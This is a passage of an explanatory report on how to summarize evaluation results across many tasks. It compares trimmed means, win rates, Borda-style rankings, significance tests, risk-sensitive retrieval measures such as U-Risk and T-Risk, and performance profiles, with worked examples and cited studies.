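Even in reinforcement learning, trimming sometimes hides failures. In *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025) found that on Atari 100k the IQM removes entire games, though it is meant to remove the occasional unlucky run. For the agents they studied, nearly every run of Boxing and Krull was in the top quarter, and nearly every run of Private Eye and Seaquest was in the bottom quarter. A researcher who wants a higher IQM therefore has little reason to work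 on the games where agents do worst. DIAMOND, the agent with the best overall mean, was the weakest of the baselines on the 13 games that are hardest for agents relative to humans, but the IQM did not show this.

In *SUN* (2026), one version of an exploration method collapsed on some runs of the two hardest mazes in a benchmark. It ranked second by IQM, which trims those runs, and fifth by the median of the mazes' average scores, which includes them. *SUN* presents this as a reason to prefer the IQM, on the grounds that it reflects typical performance. Someone who needs the method to work on hard mazes could reasonably prefer the median.

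Defenders of robust summaries can reasonably reply that trimming treats both ends of the results alike, so the IQM that drops a loss of 8 points would also drop a lucky gain of 38.4. If researchers trimmed only when the outliers were favourable, they could pick whichever summary looked best after seeing the results. The median and IQM also describe the typical task, which the twelve results are enough to estimate fairly well, whereas the mean depends heavily on how many failures the sample happened to include.

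The reply justifies reporting the IQM but not leaving out the failures. A gain of +1.37 supports the claim that the method usually helps a little, but not that it is safe to install, since the IQM would be the same if the two failures had been total.

Some summaries limit the influence of very large successes but still count failures. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) recommends dividing each score by the human world record, capping the result at 1 and taking the mean, so that every game counts but no single high score can dominate. The optimality gap works similarly. Both require a natural ceiling, which a gain over a baseline doesn't have. Clipping the twelve gains at 3 points in either direction gives a mean of +0.77, and clipping them at 5 points gives +0.43, so the result depends on which limit the analyst chooses.

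A simpler remedy is to report a second number that summarizes the worst results. Agarwal and colleagues suggest the mean of the bottom quarter of runs for researchers interested in the hardest tasks. In the twelve-task example, the mean of the bottom quarter of gains (+0.6, −6.0 and −8.0) is −4.5 points. A reader who sees this beside the IQM of +1.37 will at least know to ask which tasks failed.

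## The case for counting wins

A win rate depends only on which system did better on each task, so unlike a median gain, it can be calculated without comparing the sizes of gains on different tasks. A researcher can therefore combine an accuracy, a forecasting error and a running time in one figure without converting them to a common unit.

The scale within each task still matters, because a search dataset's score is a mean over its queries. Ferrante and colleagues' two-query example showed that the choice of measure can decide which system wins.

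Counting wins also stops any one task from dominating the result. In the twelve-task example, one task can change the win rate by at most one twelfth, or 8.3 percentage points. The baseline would win more tasks only if at least five of the ten wins became losses, but the mean gain would turn negative if the worst loss grew from 8.0 points to 9.3.

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, objects to averages because one extreme result can outweigh most of the others. Demšar accepts that a researcher may sometimes want this, but thinks we generally prefer methods that do well on as many problems as possible. That preference seems right for someone with one task who wants to know the odds of an improvement, but it is less convincing for a company that uses the method on all twelve tasks.

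Other researchers borrow from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They treat tasks as voters and systems as candidates. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Vote'n'Rank* that benchmarks have followed "unspoken utilitarian principles" by ranking systems on their mean scores, and they propose voting rules instead.

### One baseline or a whole leaderboard

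The win rate in the twelve-task example compares one method with one baseline. Leaderboards often use the mean win rate instead, which is the share of the other models that a model beats on each task, averaged over the tasks.

This is nearly the same as the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. With n models, each task gives n − 1 points to its best model, n − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0 for the worst. If there are no ties, a model's points on a task equal the number of models it beat there. Over m tasks, then,

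mean win rate = total Borda points / (m × (n − 1))

The divisor is the same for every model, so the two rules produce the same ranking. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) point this out in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* and add that MTEB, a leaderboard for models that turn text into numerical vectors, uses the Borda count directly.

The trouble with both rules is that the order of two models can depend on a third. In this invented example, models A and B are on a leaderboard with five tasks, and then someone adds model C:

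| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 70 | 64 | 50 |
| Task 2 | 66 | 60 | 41 |
| Task 3 | 81 | 75 | 62 |
| Task 4 | 58 | 60 | 59 |
| Task 5 | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| Mean score | 65.0 | 62.2 | 52.6 |
| Mean win rate before C joins | 60% | 40% | |
| Mean win rate after C joins | 60% | 70% | 20% |

A beats B on three tasks out of five and has the higher mean score. Adding C, the weakest of the three by both mean score and wins, puts B ahead of A on wins, although A's and B's scores haven't changed. On tasks 4 and 5, C scores between them, so B finishes two places above A instead of one. On the other three tasks C comes last, so A's lead over B is still one place.

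A win rate against a single baseline doesn't have this problem. If B is the baseline, A's win rate is 3 out of 5 however many other models anyone tests. But that win rate only compares A with B. If a paper uses C as the baseline for both, A wins on three tasks and B wins on all five, so B looks better even though A beats it head to head. Two methods' win rates over a shared baseline are therefore a poor guide to which method is better.

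The same thing happens with real data. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) examines tests based on a model's mean rank, which determines its mean win rate. With n models and no ties, the mean win rate is (n − mean rank) / (n − 1). The paper compares seven classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) on 54 datasets. It keeps a pair of classifiers fixed and varies which two or three of the other five are in the comparison. For some pairs, whether the difference between the two was statistically significant depended on which other classifiers were included. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) reports that researchers increasingly prefer a test that uses only the results of the two systems being compared.

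Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, relate the problem to Arrow's theorem, a result about voting from 1950. Suppose a rule has to turn any possible set of task rankings into one overall ranking of three or more models. We might want it to meet three conditions:

- If every task ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- No single task dictates the overall ranking.
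- The order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order A and B.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all three. Mean win rate fails the last one, as the example showed. The theorem doesn't apply to mean scores, because they use the sizes of the scores as well as the rankings. Zhang and Hardt use the theorem to illustrate a trade-off in which the overall ranking becomes more sensitive to changes that should be irrelevant as the order of the models varies more between tasks. This is awkward for anyone making a transfer claim, because a benchmark with varied tasks is better evidence for such a claim.

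An alternative is pairwise majority, which compares each pair of models and puts the one that wins more tasks ahead. Adding another model cannot change the order of two models already compared, but the results may not form a ranking. Suppose three tasks rank models X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Then X beats Y on two tasks, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. Such cycles may be rare at the top of a leaderboard. Gordienko and colleagues checked two large leaderboards and found that each had a model that won its comparison with every other model.

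### Why HELM switched to mean scores

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) describes the original version of HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). That version tested 30 models on 16 core "scenarios" (called tasks in this report) with seven kinds of metric, including accuracy and toxicity. HELM ranked models by mean win rate because its scenarios did not share a scale.

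Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) kept the mean win rate for *HELM Lite*, a smaller successor to HELM. Some of its scenarios count exact matches with the right answer, others measure how many words an answer shares with a reference, and the translation scenario uses another measure. They considered averaging these scores, which would have been easier to understand, but called the idea "dubious semantically". They also admitted that nobody can interpret a mean win rate without knowing which other models are in the comparison. A model with a win rate of 80% would drop if stronger models replaced the weak ones, even if its answers stayed the same.

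In March 2025, Stanford CRFM introduced HELM Capabilities, with 22 models and five scenarios, and ranked the models by mean score instead of mean win rate. It made the change because a model's win rate depends on which other models it is compared with, and because small changes in a scenario's scores can reverse ranks.

With 22 models and five scenarios, a model that overtakes one rival on one scenario raises its mean win rate by 1/21 × 1/5, or about one percentage point. If five rivals are within half a point of each other on a scenario, a half-point improvement there could take a model past all of them and add almost five percentage points to its mean win rate. The same improvement would raise its mean score by only 0.1 point.

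The switch was also easier by 2025, because four of the five scenarios in HELM Capabilities already measured accuracy from 0 to 1. Only WildBench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, needed rescaling. A shared range doesn't guarantee that a point means the same on every scenario, but the original objection, that the metrics were of different kinds, mostly no longer applied.

The new leaderboard soon had the problem that mean win rate had guarded against, a ranking decided largely by one scenario. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with a mean score of 0.679, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. Stanford CRFM attributes this primarily to Gemini's high score on the competition mathematics test Omni-MATH. Claude had the best score on two of the other four scenarios, and other models led on the remaining two. A gap of 0.005 in the mean over five scenarios is a total difference of 0.025,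 which can easily come from a single scenario.

### Three significance tests on the same twelve gains

A win rate of 10 out of 12 sounds convincing, but a method with no real advantage could get there by luck. Significance tests estimate how often that would happen. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the method made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The three common tests for comparing two systems over several tasks define "no difference" in different ways, and on the twelve gains they disagree:

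| Test | What it uses | Hypothesis it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Direction of each gain | Wins and losses are equally likely | p ≈ 0.04 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Direction, and order of size | Gains are symmetric around zero | p ≈ 0.2 |
| Paired t-test | Size of each gain | The population's mean gain is zero | t ≈ 0.1, p ≈ 0.9 |

The sign test uses the same coin-toss calculation as the 96% interval for the median. Of the 4,096 equally likely outcomes of twelve tosses, 79 have ten or more heads and another 79 have ten or more tails. The two-sided p-value is therefore 158/4,096, or 0.039.

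The Wilcoxon test ranks the gains and losses together by size, ignoring their signs. In the twelve-task example, the smallest change, +0.6, gets rank 1, and the losses of 6.0 and 8.0 get ranks 11 and 12. The ranks of the wins add up to 55 and those of the losses to 23. With twelve tasks, the smaller sum must be 13 or less for significance at the 0.05 level, so ten wins and two losses can never be significant on this test when the losses are the two largest changes. The sums would still be 55 and 23 if the worst loss were 50 points.

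The paired t-test divides the mean gain (0.10) by its standard error (0.98). The result is too close to zero to be evidence of an average effect in either direction.

Demšar advises against the t-test for this kind of comparison. The test requires differences that are comparable across datasets. With fewer than about 30 datasets, it also requires the differences to be normally distributed, and the sample is too small to check whether they are. Finally, outliers inflate the standard error, which makes real differences harder to detect. For the twelve gains, t would be 8.6 without the two failures. If the worst loss were −50, the standard error would grow to more than four points and t would be only −0.8, so even so large a failure would not produce a significant loss.

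Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon test instead and describes the sign test as weaker, meaning more likely to miss a real difference. One of Demšar's examples compares two versions of a decision-tree learning program, one with an extra tuning step, on 14 datasets. The tuned version won on ten, lost on two and tied on two. Leaving out the ties, that is the same record as in the twelve-task example, but here the losses were only 0.8 and 0.5 points, while the largest win was 6.3 points. The rank sums were 93 and 12. The smaller sum is well below 21, the limit for significance with 14 datasets, and p is about 0.01. So ten wins and two losses can be strong or weak evidence under the Wilcoxon test, depending on how large the losses are relative to the wins.

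The Wilcoxon test is a possible compromise, but it assumes that the differences come from a symmetric distribution, which may well be untrue for query expansion. *Time for a change* (2016) warns that the test is miscalibrated when this assumption fails. Many small gains and a few large losses form a highly asymmetric distribution. A p-value of 0.2 for the twelve gains is hard to interpret because the test is sensitive to both a shift in the differences and asymmetry in their distribution.

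The three results don't contradict each other, because a method can help on most tasks without helping on average. The sign test suits a win rate because both concern the chance of an improvement, regardless of its size. A claim of average improvement needs evidence about the mean, which a significant sign test doesn't provide.

All of these tests also need more tasks than many papers have. Demšar stresses that the sample size is the number of datasets, however many test items each contains. Winning on five out of five tasks gives a two-sided p-value of 2/32, or 0.06, on the sign test. ADORE's wins on five out of five BEIR datasets therefore fall just short of significance on this test, however large the gains.

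### Ties and very small wins

A win rate needs a rule for ties, and papers often don't give one. Demšar's example has ten wins, two losses and two ties. The win rate is 71% if a tie counts as no win, 79% if it counts as half a win, 83% if the researcher drops the tied datasets and 86% if it counts as a full win. The choice also affects significance. On the sign test, dropping the ties gives a p-value of 0.04, while splitting them evenly, to make 11 wins and 3 losses, gives 0.06. For the Wilcoxon test, Demšar splits the ranks of tied datasets evenly. Gordienko and colleagues' formula for the mean win rate counts a tie as a win for both models.

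Some ties are also less informative than others. On one of the two tied datasets, where the task is to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, both versions of the program had a perfect score. The tuned version could not have scored higher, so the tie is no evidence that tuning fails to help.

Tiny wins are a bigger problem, because a win rate ignores the size of each gain. A method that adds 0.1 point on each of twelve tasks has a win rate of 100% and a p-value of 0.0005 on the sign test, the same as a method that adds 5 points on each. Even if the 0.1-point gains are real, few users would notice them.

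Many small wins are also noise. If two systems are equally good and chance decides each task, each has about a 7% chance of winning at least nine out of twelve. The amount of noise depends on the dataset. If a method's gain varied from query to query with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of its average gain would be 2.8 points on BEIR's 50-query COVID-19 dataset and 0.2 points on the 10,000-query Quora dataset. A one-point win would then be weak evidence of a real improvement on the COVID-19 dataset and strong evidence on Quora, but both would add the same amount to the win rate.

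One response is to count only the wins that are statistically significant on their own dataset. Demšar reviewed papers from a leading machine learning conference between 1999 and 2003, and found that between 4% and 16% of the relevant papers did this each year. But this practice discards useful evidence, because ten small gains in the same direction can be convincing together even if none is significant alone. Counting only significant wins also favours datasets with many queries, because a small gain can only be significant there.

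Another option is to set a margin and count any smaller difference as a tie. In the twelve-task example, a one-point margin gives eight wins, two ties and two losses, but a two-point margin gives two wins, eight ties and two losses, so the method no longer looks better than the baseline. The margin therefore needs a justification from outside the results, such as the noise in repeated runs or the smallest difference users would care about.

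### How many tasks a developer would have to train on

Win counts have one more advantage, which is that they are harder to game. A developer can cheat on a benchmark by training a model on the test data. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top of a leaderboard. They did this for every model on two leaderboards. One was BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, with results for 4,507 models. The other was MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with HELM's results for 22 models. For the median model, the numbers were:

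| How the leaderboard ranks models | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 of 24 (92%) | 44.5 of 57 (78%) |
| Pairwise majority | 12 of 24 (50%) | 29 of 57 (51%) |
| Median score | 12 of 24 (50%) | 23 of 57 (40%) |
| Mean score | 13 of 24 (54%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |

A model may need to train on many more of a benchmark's tasks to match the leader's mean win rate than to match its mean score. Suppose the leader on a 24-task benchmark averages 70%, an ordinary model scores 40% on every task, and training on a task raises its score there to 100%. Each trained task then puts the ordinary model 30 points above the leader's average, offsetting an untrained task where it is 30 points below, so it can match the leader by training on 12 tasks. Now suppose the leader has a mean win rate of 95% and the ordinary model beats half of its rivals on every task. Coming first on a trained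 task gives it a win rate of 100% there, only five percentage points above the leader's average, while each untrained task leaves it 45 points below. It needs to train on 22 tasks to catch up. For a high median score, a model only has to do well on half the tasks, whatever its results on the rest.

Strong models need to train on fewer tasks to reach the top, and their developers have the most to gain. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1% of models, or 44, could reach the top under the mean score by training on five tasks or fewer, compared with about 22 under the mean win rate. On MMLU, the figures were three models out of 22 under the mean and one under the mean win rate, which must be the existing leader because it needs no training.

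The study's assumptions favor the cheating developer. It assumes that training on a task always produces a perfect score, that it never lowers the model's scores on other tasks, and that every other model's scores stay the same. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that in practice leaked test data may bring only a partial improvement and may make a model worse at other tasks.

The assumption of perfect scores probably exaggerates the advantage of mean win rate. Under the mean score, every extra point counts, so a developer who made smaller improvements would have to train on more tasks. Under mean win rate, a few points may be enough to overtake hundreds of models when thousands have similar scores. The study also holds the list of models fixed, so it does not test the effect of adding models, the kind of manipulation to which mean win rate is most exposed. The 4,507 entries on BIG-Bench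 Hard came from only 718 accounts, and a developer who can upload many models could add some that, like model C, rank just below the favoured model on the tasks where the favoured model beats its main rival.

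## The case for weighing losses more than gains

Some search researchers think even the mean, which counts every loss at its full size, gives losses too little weight, because a loss does more harm than an equal gain does good. Voorhees (2003) gives the usual reason, which is that people remember complete failures, and a few are enough to make them distrust a search system and stop using it. They then get no benefit from the searches that improved.

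### The Robust track and the geometric mean

For the yearly Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), the US standards agency NIST gives research groups the same documents and queries, then scores their results. In 2003 TREC added a Robust track, which focused on the queries that search systems handle worst.

The usual score at TREC was average precision. At each relevant document in the results, the scorer calculates the share of results so far that are relevant. Average precision is the mean of these shares, counting a zero for each relevant document the system missed. Mean average precision (MAP) is the arithmetic mean of this score over all queries.

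*Overview of TREC 2004* (Voorhees, 2004) reports strong evidence from the track's first year that tuning a system for a better average mostly improves the queries it already handles well, sometimes at the expense of the worst ones. The organisers also tried new measures that emphasised the worst queries, but these were unstable because a query on which every system scores close to zero does little to show which system is better.

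In 2004 the organisers increased the number of queries to 250 and introduced geometric MAP, which takes the geometric mean over queries instead of the arithmetic mean. Suppose a new method raises one query's score from 0.02 to 0.04 and lowers another's from 0.60 to 0.50. The arithmetic mean falls from 0.31 to 0.27, but the geometric mean rises from √(0.02 × 0.60), or 0.110, to √(0.04 × 0.50), or 0.141. The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, and the first score doubles while the second falls by a sixth.

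Voorhees found geometric MAP more stable than the 2003 measures for the same number of queries, and by 2005 it was the track's main measure, according to NIST's *Proceedings* (2005). A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so evaluators have to replace zeros with some small number, and the choice of number affects the result. If one of two queries scores 0.60 and the other zero, replacing the zero with 0.001 gives a mean ten times as high as replacing it with 0.00001.

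Geometric MAP is also more sensitive to changes in queries that score poorly than in queries that already work, so in the example above it rose even though one search got noticeably worse. Readers also can't calculate its change for the twelve-task example from the gains alone, because a loss of 8 points halves a baseline score of 0.16 but reduces one of 0.80 by only a tenth. A measure that penalises a method for breaking searches that used to work has to compare each score with the baseline's.

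### Counting what query expansion breaks

*Reducing the Risk of Query Expansion via Robust Constrained Optimization* (Collins-Thompson, 2009) treats the original query's results as the minimum acceptable and counts any query that does worse after expansion as a failure. R-Loss adds up the relevant documents that failed queries lose and ignores what the other queries gain. If expansion changes the number of relevant documents in the top twenty from 8 to 5 on one query and from 4 to 9 on another, R-Loss is 3, even though the total number of relevant documents rises by 2.

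Collins-Thompson used R-Loss to compare REXP with the standard expansion method of Indri, a research search engine, on 700 queries from six TREC collections. REXP selects more cautiously from the candidate words produced by another expansion method. It favors words related to several parts of the query, keeps a high weight on the original words, and may add no words. In the comparison, both methods gave the original and expanded queries equal weight.

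| Collection | MAP gain, Indri | MAP gain, REXP | Relevant documents lost from top 20, Indri | Same, REXP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 1&2 | +31.9% | +33.2% | 117 | 27 |
| TREC 7 | +13.8% | +15.1% | 23 | 12 |
| TREC 8 | +15.5% | +14.5% | 29 | 19 |
| wt10g (web pages) | +5.2% | +14.0% | 59 | 29 |
| Robust 2004 | +13.5% | +13.9% | 124 | 98 |
| GOV2 (US government pages) | +6.5% | +9.8% | 171 | 116 |

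REXP lost between 21% and 77% fewer relevant documents than Indri's method, with about the same average gain or a better one. (The paper's text gives 34.5% as the smallest reduction, but its table has two smaller ones.) The Robust 2004 set includes the TREC 7 and TREC 8 queries, so the six rows are not independent tests. Collins-Thompson also chose two of REXP's settings by experimenting on some queries from the first three collections. The two web collections are therefore better evidence, and REXP cut the losses on them by 51% and 32%.

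Indri's results on the same two collections show that an average can stay level or rise while individual queries get worse. On GOV2, the average share of relevant documents in the top twenty was 0.5214 both before and after expansion. Yet some queries lost a total of 171 relevant documents from their top twenty, so others must have gained about as many. On wt10g, expansion raised MAP by 5.2% but hurt slightly more queries than it helped. In the twelve-task example, by contrast, most tasks improve and the mean hardly changes.

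A method that never expands a query would score best on R-Loss alone, so Collins-Thompson plots the percentage gain in MAP (vertical axis) against R-Loss (horizontal axis). Each point on this risk-reward curve uses a different mix of the original and expanded queries, from the original alone to the expansion alone, in steps of a tenth. If one method's curve lies above and to the left of another's, it offers at least as much gain for any given R-Loss, and the two can be compared without deciding how many gained documents make up for a lost one. REXP's curve was better on all six collections, apart from one short stretch on Robust 2004.

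One histogram groups the hurt queries by the percentage of average precision they lost, and another groups the helped queries by the percentage they gained. REXP almost eliminated losses of more than 60%. It also produced fewer gains of more than 100%, because it did not expand some queries that would have gained a lot. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a loss is than a gain, which readers of the curves and histograms must decide for themselves.

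### U-Risk and T-Risk

U-Risk puts a number on it. Benham, Moffat and Culpepper, in *On The Pluses and Minuses of Risk*, trace the measure to a 2012 paper by Wang, Bennett and Collins-Thompson and to its use in TREC's Web tracks of 2013 and 2014. The formula is:

U-Risk = (sum of wins − (1 + α) × sum of losses) / number of comparisons

One sum totals the points won and the other totals the points lost, both as positive numbers. The user chooses α. U-Risk equals the mean gain when α = 0 and counts every lost point twice when α = 1.

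The twelve-task example has 15.2 points of wins and 14.0 of losses. At α = 0, U-Risk is the mean gain of +0.10. At α = 1, losses count double, and U-Risk is (15.2 − 28.0) / 12, or −1.07. The sign changes at an α of about 0.09, so the method is a net loss for anyone who thinks a lost point is at least a tenth worse than a gained one. ADORE, an expansion method, beat BM25 on all five datasets in its table, so its U-Risk equals its mean gain of 10.9 points at every α.

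A U-Risk of −1.07 could still be due to chance. *Hypothesis Testing for the Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Retrieval Systems* therefore introduced T-Risk, which is U-Risk divided by its standard error. Values below −2 indicate a statistically significant risk and values above 2 a significant benefit. For the twelve tasks, the results are:

| α | Weight of a loss | U-Risk | T-Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
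| 0 | 1 | +0.10 | +0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1.07 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 6 | −5.73 | −1.2 |
| 10 | 11 | −11.57 | −1.3 |

T-Risk would not reach −2 here at any α. Large losses inflate the standard error, as they do in the closely related t-test, so T-Risk never goes below about −1.5. Two failures in twelve tasks are too few to establish a significant risk this way, however severe anyone considers them. A T-Risk of −0.6 is therefore no reason to think the method is safe.

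Search researchers devised these measures for queries, and applying them to whole datasets can miss most of the losses. Suppose a dataset has 100 queries, of which 60 gain 10 points, 10 lose 40 points and 30 stay the same. The dataset's score rises by 2 points, so a calculation over datasets records a win and no loss. U-Risk calculated over the queries at α = 1 is (600 − 800) / 100, or −2.0. If losses deserve more weight because people leave after a failed search, they should be counted on individual searches.

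### How much more a loss should count

Benham and colleagues make three complaints about U-Risk and the measures derived from it. One is that there is no agreed value for α. In ten papers they found five different sets of values, ranging from 1 to 20. They suggest α = 1 as a reference point, since the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman found that people feel a loss of money about twice as strongly as an equal gain. But they note that only studies of users could show whether the same ratio applies to search results.

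Another complaint is about the "plus one" in the formula. When α = 2, losses count triple, but a reader will probably assume they count double. The sign is confusing too, because a high U-Risk is good, the opposite of what "high risk" usually means. Benham and colleagues propose replacing 1 + α with a single number, the weight of a loss, and reversing the sign. In their version, the twelve-task example would have a loss weight of 2 and a risk of +1.07, which is much easier to explain.

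The choice of α can decide which system looks best. Dinçer, Ounis and Macdonald's *Tackling Biased Baselines in the Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Retrieval Systems* compared the top eight entries from TREC's 2012 Web track with a standard configuration of Indri. The entry with the highest average score ranked second at α = 1 and fourth at α = 5. Its average gain over Indri was 11.8 points, compared with 11.0 for the entry that overtook it, but its losses came to 6.2 points per query, compared with 4.2. These figures imply that the two change places at an α of about 0.4, lower than any value in the ten papers.

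The ranking also depends on the baseline. At α = 10, the entry that came fourth against Indri came first against a different baseline. Dinçer and colleagues explain that a baseline favours systems that resemble it, since they do badly on the same queries and so record fewer losses. For comparisons between unrelated systems, they suggest using the average or best score across systems on each query as the baseline. Query expansion mostly avoids this problem, because its natural baseline is the same search engine without expansion.

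A more basic difficulty, I think, is hidden in the arithmetic: two systems can each look worse than the other.

In the twelve-task example, switching from the baseline to the new method has a U-Risk of −1.07 at α = 1. For a team that already uses the new method, switching back would gain 14.0 points and lose 15.2, for a U-Risk of (14.0 − 2 × 15.2) / 12, or −1.37. By this measure, each team should keep the method it already uses. Dinçer and colleagues used each of eight entries in turn as the baseline, and at α = 10 all 56 comparisons were negative, even the switch from the worst entry, with an average score of 0.166, to the best, with 0.313.

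That much caution is hard to defend, but a milder preference for the existing system can be reasonable because its users have learned what it does well and may have built their work around it. U-Risk is therefore useful for deciding whether to replace a system people already use, but poorly suited to choosing between two new systems that nobody depends on.

U-Risk also treats one loss of 8 points and eight losses of 1 point as equally bad, though users may not notice the small ones. Benham and colleagues tried a smooth curve that gives little weight to small changes in either direction and much more to large ones. They compared it with the usual straight-line penalty, with losses counting double, on 48 entries from the 2012 Web track. The two versions of U-Risk ranked the entries similarly (0.90 on a measure where 1 means full agreement). They found no evidence that the smooth curve would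 change the outcome of an evaluation, but stressed that they had used only one collection and one search measure. With the smooth curve, two of the eight leading entries changed from a net benefit to a net risk, although none of the eight results was statistically significant under T-Risk.

The premise that failures drive people away also needs better evidence. Benham and colleagues observe that researchers have chosen α more from caution than from measurements of what users experience. Losses may well deserve extra weight, but no studies yet show how much.

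### Gains, losses and the worst drop in tests of AI agents

A paper can avoid choosing α by reporting total gains and total losses separately. *VISE* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this for skills, which are written instructions like those Prompt2Skill produces. The researchers ran each task with and without a skill and scored the results from 0 to 100. They added up the improvements and the losses separately and divided each sum by the total number of tasks, including those whose scores did not change. The mean gain is the first figure minus the second.

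They applied this to two existing methods for improving skills, SkillEvolver on 81 tasks and CoEvoSkills on 85, and evaluated each twice. The row that counts losses double is calculated from their figures and equals U-Risk at α = 1.

| | SkillEvolver, first | SkillEvolver, second | CoEvoSkills, first | CoEvoSkills, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains per task | 30.9 | 28.3 | 17.1 | 19.4 |
| Losses per task | 5.3 | 3.3 | 6.9 | 9.5 |
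| Mean gain | +25.6 | +25.0 | +10.2 | +10.0 |
| Mean gain, losses counted double | +20.3 | +21.7 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Tasks that improved | 27 | 26 | 17 | 18 |
| Tasks that got worse | 6 | 3 | 9 | 10 |

CoEvoSkills looks useful and steady by its mean gain. But its losses grew between the two evaluations, and its benefit almost disappears when they count double. SkillEvolver would still have a positive result if losses counted five times as much as gains. The losses were also severe, with the six tasks that got worse in SkillEvolver's first evaluation falling by about 72 points on average.

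Some of these losses were probably due to chance, since an agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. None of the six tasks that got worse in SkillEvolver's first evaluation got worse in its second. For CoEvoSkills, six of the nine tasks that got worse in the first evaluation did so again in the second, which looks more like real harm. Giving losses more weight also gives this noise more weight. If two identical agents' scores differ by 10 points on every task, and each agent is equally likely to score higher, their expected mean difference is zero but their expected U-Risk at α = 1 is −5.

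Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, adds a limit on the worst single drop. Cortex is a tool that tests each proposed instruction for a coding agent before adding it to the developer's files. In the final test, the agent attempts each task three times with the instruction and three times without it. Cortex considers only the tasks where the instruction reached the agent, and keeps it if:

- at least one task improved;
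- the agent gained at least two more successful attempts than it lost, over all tasks together;
- no task lost more than one of its three attempts;
- no task that always succeeded before lost any;
- the agent used the instruction at least once.

Giampieri limits the worst drop instead of the total loss because a broken task and scattered bad luck can produce the same total. If one task falls from two successes in three to none, the total loss is the same as when two tasks each fall from two successes to one, but only the first case suggests that the instruction broke something. By this reasoning, the 8.0-point loss in the twelve-task example could justify rejecting the method, whatever the results on the other eleven tasks.

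A limit on the worst drop becomes harder to meet as the number of tasks grows, because each task adds another chance of an unlucky result. Suppose an instruction has no effect and the agent succeeds on 95% of attempts at each of ten tasks. There is a 73% chance that, on at least one task, the agent will succeed three times without the instruction and fail at least once with it. Cortex therefore repeats the test on the tasks that dropped, and rejects the instruction only if one of them drops again. In this example, that reduces the chance of a false rejection to about 14%.

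In one of Giampieri's trials, a rule about how code should read the current time won more attempts than it lost. But it also made a previously reliable task fail once, and again in the repeat test, so Cortex rejected it. A narrower rule that applied to only three files replaced it.

Giampieri also gave Cortex five deliberately harmful instructions, and it kept none of them. This is weak evidence that the limits work. The agent never opened two of the instructions, and Cortex tested the other three on tasks that mostly failed already, so they could do little further harm. One of the three did cause a task to fail that had succeeded without it, but Cortex reached no verdict because no task in that trial could have shown a gain.

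## The case for showing every task

Another response to conflicting summaries is to print every per-task gain, since readers can't recover the gains from a summary. For a method tested on twelve tasks, the gains fit on one line, and a reader can use them to calculate the mean, the median, the win rate or U-Risk at any α.

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers should report results separately for any feature of a problem likely to affect performance, and publish the result on every test item. One of its examples is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The paper also cites an earlier analysis, which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results.

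### Sorted plots and performance profiles

The simplest display is a bar chart of the per-task gains, sorted from best to worst, with each task's name under its bar. In the twelve-task example, ten bars would rise above zero, none higher than 2.4 points, and two would drop to −6 and −8. Readers could see that the method usually helps a little and sometimes fails badly, and they would know which two tasks to examine.

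With a hundred tasks the bars become hard to label, and comparing several methods takes several charts. A performance profile copes better with both. It is a curve showing, for every possible threshold, the share of tasks with a result above it. These are some points on the curve for the twelve gains:

| Threshold (points) | Tasks with a larger gain | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 12 | 100% |
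| −7 | 11 | 92% |
| −5 | 10 | 83% |
| 0 | 10 | 83% |
| +1 | 8 | 67% |
| +1.4 | 6 | 50% |
| +2 | 2 | 17% |
| +3 | 0 | 0% |

The win rate is the height of the curve at zero, and the median is where the curve crosses 50%. The mean is the area under the curve to the right of zero (15.2/12, or 1.27) minus the area above the curve to the left of zero (14.0/12, or 1.17), which gives +0.10. Changing one task's result can raise or lower the curve by at most 1/12 at any threshold, but a worse loss still visibly extends the curve further to the left.

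Dolan and Moré introduced performance profiles in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*. These are curves for comparing solvers, programs that find the best solution to a mathematical problem. According to *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026), they are still among the most widely used tools in that field. The original version expresses each solver's time on a problem as a multiple of the fastest solver's time, and the curve shows the share of problems solved within each multiple. If a solver fails on some problems, its curve levels off below 100%, so researchers don't have to drop those problems or invent a penalty for them.

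In one of their comparisons, a solver called LOQO was the fastest on about 61% of problems. But to solve three quarters of the problems, LOQO needed up to 13.9 times the fastest solver's time, while MINOS needed only up to 4.3 times. A third solver, SNOPT, was fastest less often than either but solved over 90% of the problems. Which solver is best depends on how much the user minds a slow run or a failure, and each user can decide from the curves.

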